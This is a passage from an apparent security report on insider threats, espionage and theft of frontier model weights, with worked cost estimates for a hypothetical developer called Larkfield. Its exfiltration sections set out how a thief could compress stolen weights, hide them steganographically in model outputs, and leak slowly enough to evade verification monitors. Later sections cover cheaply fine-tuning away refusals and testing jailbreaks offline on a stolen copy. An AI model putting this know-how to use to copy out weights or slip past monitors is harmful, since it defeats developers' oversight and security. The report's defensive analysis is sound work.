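The incident also showed that Larkfield's map for copying should have an arrow for its labelling contractor. Anthropic made the same mistake in its February risk report, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Adding an arrow from the contractor to the customer interface would increase the contractor's blast radius from zero assets to two.

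Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's feedback platforms without its biological filters between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors vetted them. Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. If one in 10,000 of the users had bad intentions, about five such people would have had access.

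The internal setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording the traffic they flagged. Google could use its logs to reconstruct what Ding had done, but Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts with one of its models. Staff read some of the conversations the model flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the past, though it is Anthropic's own account and covers only what people typed on those platforms.

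A supplier can also expose a developer if all its staff are honest. In the October breach of Fireworks, for example, intruders gained access to keys that customers had stored there. A developer should ask both how carefully a supplier vets its staff and what the supplier's systems can access.

### Spies: charges, reports and warnings

Nobody has proved in court in any of these cases that a foreign state used an insider to steal secrets from a frontier AI developer. The evidence about state involvement consists of criminal charges, company statements and press reports, which are not equally reliable.

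In October 2026, the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The device was a $14 Chinese-made circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). The board's origin is weak evidence of who wanted the recordings, because so many cheap electronics come from China. If the allegation is true, it shows how little an insider has to spend. An engineer can bring the device in a bag without having to get past the guards as an outsider would. However, a bug in a meeting room would pick up plans and ideas, not model weights.

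In November, American prosecutors charged a Russian man, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow. They accuse him of compiling dossiers on employees of a defence technology company and their families, photographing laptop screens at café tables near its offices, and following one woman for nearly 30 miles until she went to a police car for help. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, which makes data analysis software and is not a frontier AI developer. Prosecutors allege a direct link to a state, which is absent from the public details of the OpenAI case, but no court has tested the charges yet.

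Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. In a version filed before its stock market listing in November, the company wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

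Companies list nearly every kind of risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that anyone has been pressured. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and companies can face serious penalties for misleading investors. But the applicants may not have been spies, since some people use false identities simply to get a salary they couldn't otherwise earn.

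Constantin also summarises a Financial Times report from November, which relied on people familiar with the companies' plans. It described a broad effort by technology companies to catch up with spying by hostile governments. Reports like this are better evidence of what companies fear than of what spies have done. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance". AI companies benefit if the public agrees, because they can then more easily ask the government for help.

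It is still very likely that states are trying. They have obvious reasons to want frontier models, and RAND's experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer would be unwise to wait for a conviction before protecting itself, but it should know it is acting on a plausible guess.

### What the defences would have stopped

Background checks at hiring are the most familiar defence, but they would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after joining Google and took outside jobs later still. Repeated checks would have had a better chance. RAND's SL3 calls for screening people with sensitive access every six months, so Ding would have been screened about three times between his first upload and his exposure. By April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive was telling investors that Ding was its chief technology officer, so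 a check for undeclared jobs might have found this one.

Hiring checks matter more for applicants with false identities and for contractors. Anthropic could ask its vendors to meet its own standard, or vet the contractors itself. Checking 50,000 people at $100 each would cost $5 million. It might be cheaper to let fewer contractors hold open-ended conversations with the most capable models, since some rating work needs only a fixed set of answers.

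Need-to-know access limits how much any one insider can take. Google had already restricted access to the documents Ding took, but his job allowed him to see them. The rule works better for weights, since few researchers need a copy of the file. Companies can also restrict access to their offices. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin. Most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

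Office security doesn't protect work that people take elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that seeing a screen can be enough to reveal a valuable technique, so D'iu's alleged café photographs are relevant to AI developers too. The highest levels of protection they describe might require limits on remote work.

Two-party approval would have been hard to apply to Ding's documents. If 500 engineers each opened 20 confidential documents a day and each approval took a minute, the approvals would take 167 hours a day. That is full-time work for about 21 people, who would soon approve everything without reading it. Requests to copy a complete checkpoint are much rarer, so a second person has time to examine each one properly. But an approver might do a friend a favour, as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge did, quite possibly without knowing that it helped to hide a theft.

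Insider-risk teams look for warning signs such as unusual downloads or an undeclared job. Anthropic has recruited people from the American intelligence services to watch for risks among its staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Such people know how foreign intelligence services choose and approach targets, which few software engineers do. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because a company that catches a spy may choose not to disclose it.

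The salaries are a minor expense. Anthropic advertised a job for an intelligence specialist at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, according to The American Prospect. A team of twenty at that pay would cost about $4 million a year. Larkfield would lose $500 million in a theft, so the team would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of theft by about 0.8 percentage points.

### What the defences cost

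Slower research is a much larger drawback. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. Only people formally admitted to a project could discuss it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed their collaboration. Nobody has published a measurement of the delay. If a group of 500 researchers lost 2% of their working time, the company would in effect lose ten researchers. That loss is worth accepting to protect the weights of a frontier model, but not to protect an idea that rivals will publish in a few months.

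Treating employees as suspects because of their nationality does more harm and prevents less theft than it seems to. Suppose that Larkfield has 2,000 employees, 500 of them citizens of a rival state, and that two of the 2,000 can be expected to steal. Suppose also that each of the 500 is ten times as likely to steal as anyone else, which is a very unfavourable assumption. Dismissing all 500 would remove about 77% of the expected thieves, but also a quarter of the staff, and only about one in 325 of the people dismissed would have been a thief. The 77% is an overestimate, because a state that knew of the policy would recruit citizens of other countries, as Cuba recruited Ana Montes.

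Barring people because of their nationality would also be illegal for OpenAI under federal and California law, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

Governments can impose the same exclusion by order. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new Mythos and Fable models. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to a Weiss Ratings investor newsletter, *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within hours and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control (Fortune, 2026). A lasting rule of this kind could exclude engineers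 who maintain a model's security along with those who might steal it.

Monitoring has a similar problem with false alarms, even when it ignores nationality. Suppose Larkfield's insider-risk software flags 80% of thieves and 1% of honest employees in a year. With two thieves among 2,000 staff, it would flag one or two thieves and about 20 innocent people, so more than 90% of those flagged would be innocent. Larkfield should therefore respond to a flag by searching the logs discreetly, and accuse the employee only if the search finds evidence. This would have helped Google, which questioned Ding before it had found his earlier uploads.

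Employees who expect to be accused may also stop reporting problems. Someone who reports that a system is badly protected has to admit having looked at it, and may worry that the insider-risk team will ask why. This would weaken security as well as make work unpleasant, because companies rely heavily on people to tell them about problems. Anthropic learned of its contractors' key from a tip, and OpenAI's earliest warning in 2026 came from its own staff.

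Developers can reduce this drawback by keeping reports of problems separate from investigations of staff. Anthropic has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, an open forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reports that the company has broken its own safety commitments. However, an anonymous channel gives staff little protection if the insider-risk team can look up who opened the reporting page. The people who run the monitoring tools should have no access to those records, and the developer should include that limit on its dependency map, as it would any other.

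## Experiments on copying weights out of a data centre and preventing it

An employee or intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to copy them out of the data centre, which is slow because the file is large. A one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one night.

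A developer can make this much slower with an egress limit, which is a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 18.5 days, and the thief has to stay unnoticed throughout. Anthropic already uses such limits, which are feasible because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical user gets about ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. If requests came evenly through the day, a cap of 10 megabits per second would be enough for 3.6 million such users.

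However, the cap has to rise with the number of users and the amount of data each one receives. A service with 100 million text users would need about 280 megabits per second, which could carry the whole model out in 16 hours. A user who also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video each day needs nearly 40,000 times as much data as one who gets only text. The 10-megabit-per-second cap would serve about 90 such users.

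### Compressing a stolen model

A thief can also compress the weights before copying them out. Developers often compress their own models, but usually to no less than a quarter of the original size, because a compressed model still has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief has to unpack the model only once, and can then spend days repairing the damage done by compression. Brown and colleagues published a paper in January 2026 showing how much smaller a thief can therefore make the weights.

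Their method replaces each group of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so the thief sends only the list and references to it. The restored weights are approximate, but further training recovers much of the lost ability. For the smaller of their two main test models, this further training used 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training.

The table shows the scores after repair on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

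| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Compression to 1.15 bits shrank the weights 14-fold and lowered the exam score by 1.6 points, though Brown and colleagues describe the result as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Still, it kept a remarkable amount of its ability. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the stolen weights and not from the retraining.

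The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It got only a twentieth as much retraining, so it is unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining, which a state could afford.

The claim that weights can be compressed 100-fold or more has weaker support. It rests mainly on Llama-3-70B, whose weights the method could shrink 160-fold with little average error. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. Its 70 billion weights would fit in less than a gigabyte, under a third of the size of the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B, which seems implausibly small. The average error can also be low because the weights were small numbers to begin with.

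The table below shows how compression changes the calculations for the two-terabyte model. The last column assumes that the developer has a 5% chance each day of noticing the thief.

| Compression | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a 10-megabit cap | Chance of finishing unnoticed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 16-fold | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 94% |
| 100-fold | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 99% |

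Compressing the weights 100-fold cancels a 100-fold cut in transfer speed. However, the thief would have to compress them on the victim's machines, and the paper leaves out the time this takes and the risk of being noticed.

For Larkfield, the chance that a criminal group could copy the weights out before anyone stopped it was 50%. An egress limit that cut this to 10% would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 14% to 3%, the same reduction as two-party approval with separate phones would give. If compression raised the chance of copying the weights out from 10% to 30%, the yearly chance of theft would rise to about 9%.

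### Hiding weights in answers

The thief whom Brown and colleagues have in mind has already taken over a serving machine and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't enter the building. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief hides pieces of the weights in the model's own answers to fake accounts. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. The time it takes is

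days = compressed size ÷ (accounts × data per account per day × share that can carry hidden data).

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and that up to a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. With the highest values, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
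| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These assumptions favour the thief. Running 200,000 fake accounts is a large operation, and 32-fold compression is more than either model in the exam tests underwent. The paper also assumes only a 0.1% chance of detection a day, which gives the text-only thief an 83% chance of going undetected for 188 days. At 5% a day, that chance is less than one in 10,000. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the times themselves, and they suggest a cheap precaution. Brown and colleagues propose physically separating the machines that generate speech and video from those that hold the language model, so that only text has to leave the language model's machines.

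A developer can also check the model's answers for hidden data. A model picks each token partly at random, but a recorded number called a seed fixes the random choices, so a trusted machine can repeat a request and should get almost the same answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed repeating a secret random sample of requests. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their check cut the amount of data a thief could hide in answers to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200.

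Uncompromised machines also produce slightly different outputs, because tiny rounding differences can change a close choice between two tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that raising an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous under the earlier rule would flag nearly all innocent traffic within 250 answers. The paper's method, which adds up evidence across answers, raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught thieves who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, but missed some who knew the seed and leaked very slowly.

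One leak that it missed carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, copying out the two-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. A thief who controlled that entire output would need almost 11 years, or about eight months with 16-fold compression. Copying out a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. Checking answers therefore protects large files much better than small secrets, and a developer should keep its keys off the serving machines as far as possible.

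### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the model:

- **Making it harder to compress.** Extra training made the weights less alike, which increased the compressed size by 3 to 10%. Under the 10-megabit cap, that would add at most three hours to a 28-hour theft.
- **Changing the weights regularly.** The developer rearranges the numbers every so often without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could undo this cheaply for a single layer, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.
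- **Watermarking.** The developer hides a code in the weights that records when and where it stored that copy. Adding the code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens with no errors after correction.

They favour watermarking because it is cheap and works fairly well. A watermark could let a developer identify which data centre a leaked copy came from, though it can't prevent the theft. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and the thief they describe retrains the model on about 800 times as many tokens. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a state runs them in secret.

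### Routes around the limit

An egress limit protects only the routes it covers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If the 10-megabit cap applied to each server separately, together they could send two terabytes in under three minutes, so the cap has to cover their combined traffic.

A developer also has to send each new model to every data centre that serves it, and under the cap one delivery would take 18.5 days. It therefore needs a faster route for weights, such as a private line that connects only its own sites, and that route needs its own protection. Backups, logs and software updates leave the network too. In OpenAI's July breach, sandboxes that were supposed to be offline reached the internet through a package service, so a cap on the sandboxes' own connections would have missed that traffic.

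None of these experiments took place on a developer's real network, and in all of them the thief already controls a machine that holds readable weights. They provide some evidence about the chance of copying weights out from that point, but not about how many thieves would gain control of such a machine.

Someone with physical access to the data centre could copy the weights without using the network. A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second can copy two terabytes of uncompressed weights in about 33 minutes. Someone in the building could also try to read the weights from the hardware while the model runs.

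### Scrambling memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, defends against people who can copy a chip's raw memory or watch the traffic to it, but don't control the serving software. It loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces around the memory, and fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic. The serving software keeps a record of where each piece is, so the model works as before.

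The defence cut the share of memory laid out in order from over 90% to under 3% on the two models for which Jain and colleagues give figures. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy without the defence, but not even 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic also meant that copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay in answering, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time. For a two-terabyte model, the added time would be about 37 minutes if the pieces loaded one after another, and much less if many chips loaded them at once. That is a small delay for a service that runs for weeks.

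The tests covered models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers simulated the attack on the connection and used it to rebuild a small image classifier. A cleverer attacker might use patterns in the numbers to work out which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible. CloakLM would not protect against the thief in the compression experiments, who controls the serving machine and can look up where each piece is.

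### Encrypted processing and the attacks on it

Confidential computing is meant to keep out even the operator of a rented machine. How much output is lost by using it depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same B200 chips with the protection on and off. Well-configured services lost about 1 to 3% of their output, standard software lost 30 to 40%, and training lost 10 to 13%. A developer needs about 3% more machines to make up a 3% loss, but 54% more to make up a 35% loss.

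Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they didn't test whether the protection works. But other measurements also suggest that the 10 to 20% delay Jain and colleagues report is too pessimistic for well-run services. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), one of the two studies Jain and colleagues cite for that figure, found that older H100 chips lost 4 to 8% of their output. Both that study and *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the H200, found that the loss shrinks when a machine handles more requests together.

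The weights stay readable inside the protected area because running a model requires direct access to their values, as Anthropic has pointed out. The software that serves the model also runs there, and according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), that software environment has full power to configure the chip. Confidential computing can stop a dishonest data centre operator, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in the developer's own serving software is already inside the protected area.

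Even the protection against data-centre operators has a serious weakness. Before a developer's key service releases a decryption key, it can require a signed statement from the machine that the protection is on, a process called attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract the secret key behind these statements from a fully updated Intel machine, and could then forge the statements. They also passed Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection. A dishonest operator could probably use the same method to get a developer's key service to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

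The attack works because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires new hardware, and waiting for that is unrealistic. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix.

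A remote hacker can't do this alone, because someone has to install the device. Chuang and colleagues suggest giving secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure buildings. This is sensible, but developers still have to trust the guards and technicians, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Hardware that never releases weights

The most ambitious proposal is to build a chip that can't output its weights. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggested hardware that would require weights leaving it to be encrypted. *AI Security Priorities* describes a stricter design, a version of the device that RAND wants for SL5. It would have no operating system and could do only the calculations needed to run a model. The weights would go into a memory that can be written only once. That memory would connect to the part that handles questions and answers only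 through fixed pathways designed to keep weights from leaking. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets.

The device has so few functions that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it is secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU. The agenda suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. It cites estimates from leading firms that a case able to resist attacks by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and predicts that the complete device is several years away.

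A competitor could still use such a device's answers for distillation. The agenda proposes limiting what the answers reveal, for instance by withholding the model's exact probabilities and its chain of thought, but it calls the problem unsolved. The device would also protect only the copies of the weights inside it. Even if Larkfield put one in every rented serving machine, a thief could still take the weights from its training cluster.

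## What happens after weights are stolen or leaked

A developer that discovers a theft can change its passwords and rebuild its servers, but the thief's copy of the weights will still work. Nobody can recall weights that companies publish on purpose either, and people can copy and pass them on indefinitely (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Larkfield's map stops at the weights, so the company has to follow the effects outside its own systems to judge how bad a theft would be.

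### Safeguards that stay behind

Stolen weights run on the thief's machines, so the developer's logs, account bans and filters (separate programs that check questions and answers) no longer apply. In a case from May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to study how a highly dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, but its filters block high-risk biology on the stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. With stolen frontier weights, the researcher could have used a much stronger model, and Anthropic would never have learned of the project. Anthropic was assessing its own filters, and it also describes work on toxins that the filters let through by design. In those cases it relied on banning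 the accounts, which it could not do after a theft.

Developers teach a model to refuse some requests by training it on examples. A stolen model keeps these refusals, but the thief can remove them by training it on examples of compliance. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort, and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it.

A rough calculation suggests that a thief could quickly retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. Training takes up to about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so if 10 million tokens of examples are enough, a one-trillion-parameter model needs up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Sixteen accelerators that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under three hours, provided the thief saves memory by training only a small set of added weights. Leaving dangerous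 material out of the original training data would probably protect better, because the thief would then have to find that knowledge elsewhere.

### Practising on a stolen copy

A thief may also use the stolen copy to practice attacks on the version still in use, which customers let read their email and run code on their systems. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past the model's refusals, and the developer bans an account after 50 attempts. An attacker on the live service would need about 200 accounts to find one prompt that works. On private machines, the attacker can make all 10,000 attempts unnoticed, and can also use the weights to calculate which changes of wording are most likely to work.

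A prompt found this way will probably work on the live model too, since the weights are the same. The developer's filters may still block it, because the thief hasn't been able to test prompts against them. But filters are often AI models too, and a thief who reaches the serving fleet might also take their weights. Larkfield should therefore add its filters to its map and rate the harm from copying them as high. If it knows about a theft, it can also retrain the live model so that prompts developed on the copy are less likely to work.

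### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and accept a licence that prohibited commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

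Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the leaker was most likely someone with early access. Meta did not deny the leak. The four models had 118 billion parameters in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes just over five hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A two-terabyte model would take less than two days at that speed, so its size would do little to stop it from spreading.

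gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reports that by 4 March one user had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a hobbyist could get with one expensive graphics card. Others put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests, which could remove copies from websites but not from people's computers. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

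Critics expected the leak to cause harm quickly. One predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in an article reproduced by The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. There seems to be no well-documented case of serious harm that depended on the leaked copy. This is only modestly reassuring, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and LLaMA was much weaker than today's models. LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, but OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

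### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he described it as an old model that the company had distributed "quite openly".

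The leaked files were quantised, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to make the model smaller. Another user soon published an unquantised version, which was easier to train further but didn't restore the lost precision. In early tests reported by The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Enthusiasts choose which tests to publicise, so these results may overstate the model's ability, but Mistral had clearly lost control of a model it could have sold.

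Mensch treated the leak as a joke. He left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Leaving them up did Mistral little harm, since it already had better models and a takedown would have come too late. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user was much angrier and argued that people who celebrate stolen models discourage companies from sharing them. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, but it isn't clear whether that is how Mistral traced it to a customer.

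The model's origin also shows that starting from another company's weights can save time. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, using weights that Meta had released. Mensch said the company did this to start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral used those weights legally, but a thief could save time in the same way by retraining stolen ones.

### When a state steals in secret

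In both leaks, the person responsible apparently had lawful access or got the files from someone who did, and then published them. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. It would gain less if its enemies had the model too, and if it published the weights, the developer would know to look for an intruder.

A public leak gives the model to many people with little computing power. Some will misuse it, but security researchers can also study it, and the developer knows which model to stop relying on. After a secret theft, the model may have only one new user, with large data centres and professional hackers. Unaware of the theft, the developer would have nobody to send a takedown request to, would keep running the same model with the same weaknesses, and might plan around a lead over its rivals that it no longer has.

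Licences wouldn't restrain such a user. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. The mild consequences of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are therefore poor evidence of what a state would do with a current frontier model, though better evidence of what happens when hobbyists get a nearly outdated one.

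### The hardware a thief needs

A large model needs many more chips than LLaMA, because all its weights usually have to be in accelerator memory at once. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory and its older H100 has 80. For a model with one trillion parameters, a thief would need at least this many chips to hold the weights:

| Storage per weight | Size of the weights | B200 chips | H100 chips |
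|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2,000 gigabytes | 12 | 25 |
| One byte | 1,000 gigabytes | 6 | 13 |
| Half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 3 | 7 |

Each conversation also takes up working memory on the chips. B200s usually come eight to a server, so a thief who keeps the full two bytes per weight would use two servers, with a total of 2,880 gigabytes. Loading the weights leaves 880 gigabytes free, enough for 100 simultaneous conversations of 8.8 gigabytes each.

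In the simplest kind of model, the chips read every weight once for each new token. Sixteen B200s can read about 128 terabytes per second, enough to read the whole model 64 times. If they reach half that speed in practice, each conversation gets 32 tokens per second. Each reading can serve all 100 conversations, so together they get 3,200 tokens per second, or about 276 million a day. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they would run faster.

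If a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, the two servers cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. A crime syndicate in RAND's class OC3, with up to $1 million to spend on an operation, could afford that. A lone professional with $10,000 could rent the servers for six and a half days, or run a half-byte copy on four chips for 26 days. That might be long enough to look for flaws in a target's software.

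Competing with the developer would take far more computing power. A rival would need about 2,500 of these pairs of servers, or 40,000 chips, to give 100 million users ten pages of text a day (roughly 7,000 tokens per user). The need for computing power is therefore a serious obstacle to a company that wants to sell a stolen model, but not to a small group that wants to use one.

### Software, know-how and time

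The thief also needs software to run the model. This was easy for LLaMA, because the leak included the whole package, and for Miqu, because programs for Llama 2 already existed. A model with a secret design would be harder to run. The thief would have to work out how the layers fit together and how the model turns text into tokens, then write software that spreads the work over 16 chips. A state or a competing AI company could probably do this in weeks with a few good engineers. Ordinary criminals might never manage it, unless they also stole the serving software, which is tiny compared with the weights and is on the same machines.

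The thief would also lack the staff who know where the model tends to fail and how to train its successor, so the copy would gradually become outdated. Its advantage over models that anyone can download lasts roughly

months of advantage = months by which it leads free models − months needed to steal it and get it running.

If a model is eight months ahead of freely available ones and stealing it takes three months, the thief has a five-month advantage. Some gains would last longer. For example, a hacker could use those months to collect unknown software flaws, each of which stays useful until someone fixes it. But if the theft would take longer than the model's lead lasts, the thief would do better to wait for a comparable free model.

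### Distillation

Some rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, which is safer for them than stealing its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the three, was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

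The companies wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, which produces good training material. DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria, so that a new model could learn from the grades by trial and error.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said distillation was the core of the strategy at six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out what the company spent to get such data.

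The advisory is very specific, but some of its details don't match the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or may have combined several campaigns. They write only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the government directed them. It also reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

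Distillation is a normal research method. LawAI notes that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about the use of fake accounts, violations of terms of use, and the scale of the distillation.

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability copied | part, mostly on the tasks in the prompts | all of it |
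| Access to the model's internal numbers | no | yes |
| Models the developer hasn't released | out of reach | within reach if the thief can get to the file |
| Further training | essential | optional |
| The developer's chance to intervene | throughout the campaign | until the thief finishes copying |

At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 7 trillion used to train the small Qwen2-1.5B model in the compression experiments. A distiller therefore needs to start with a capable model of its own, which it then improves using the answers. It also needs access to the original model. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems would not need public access.

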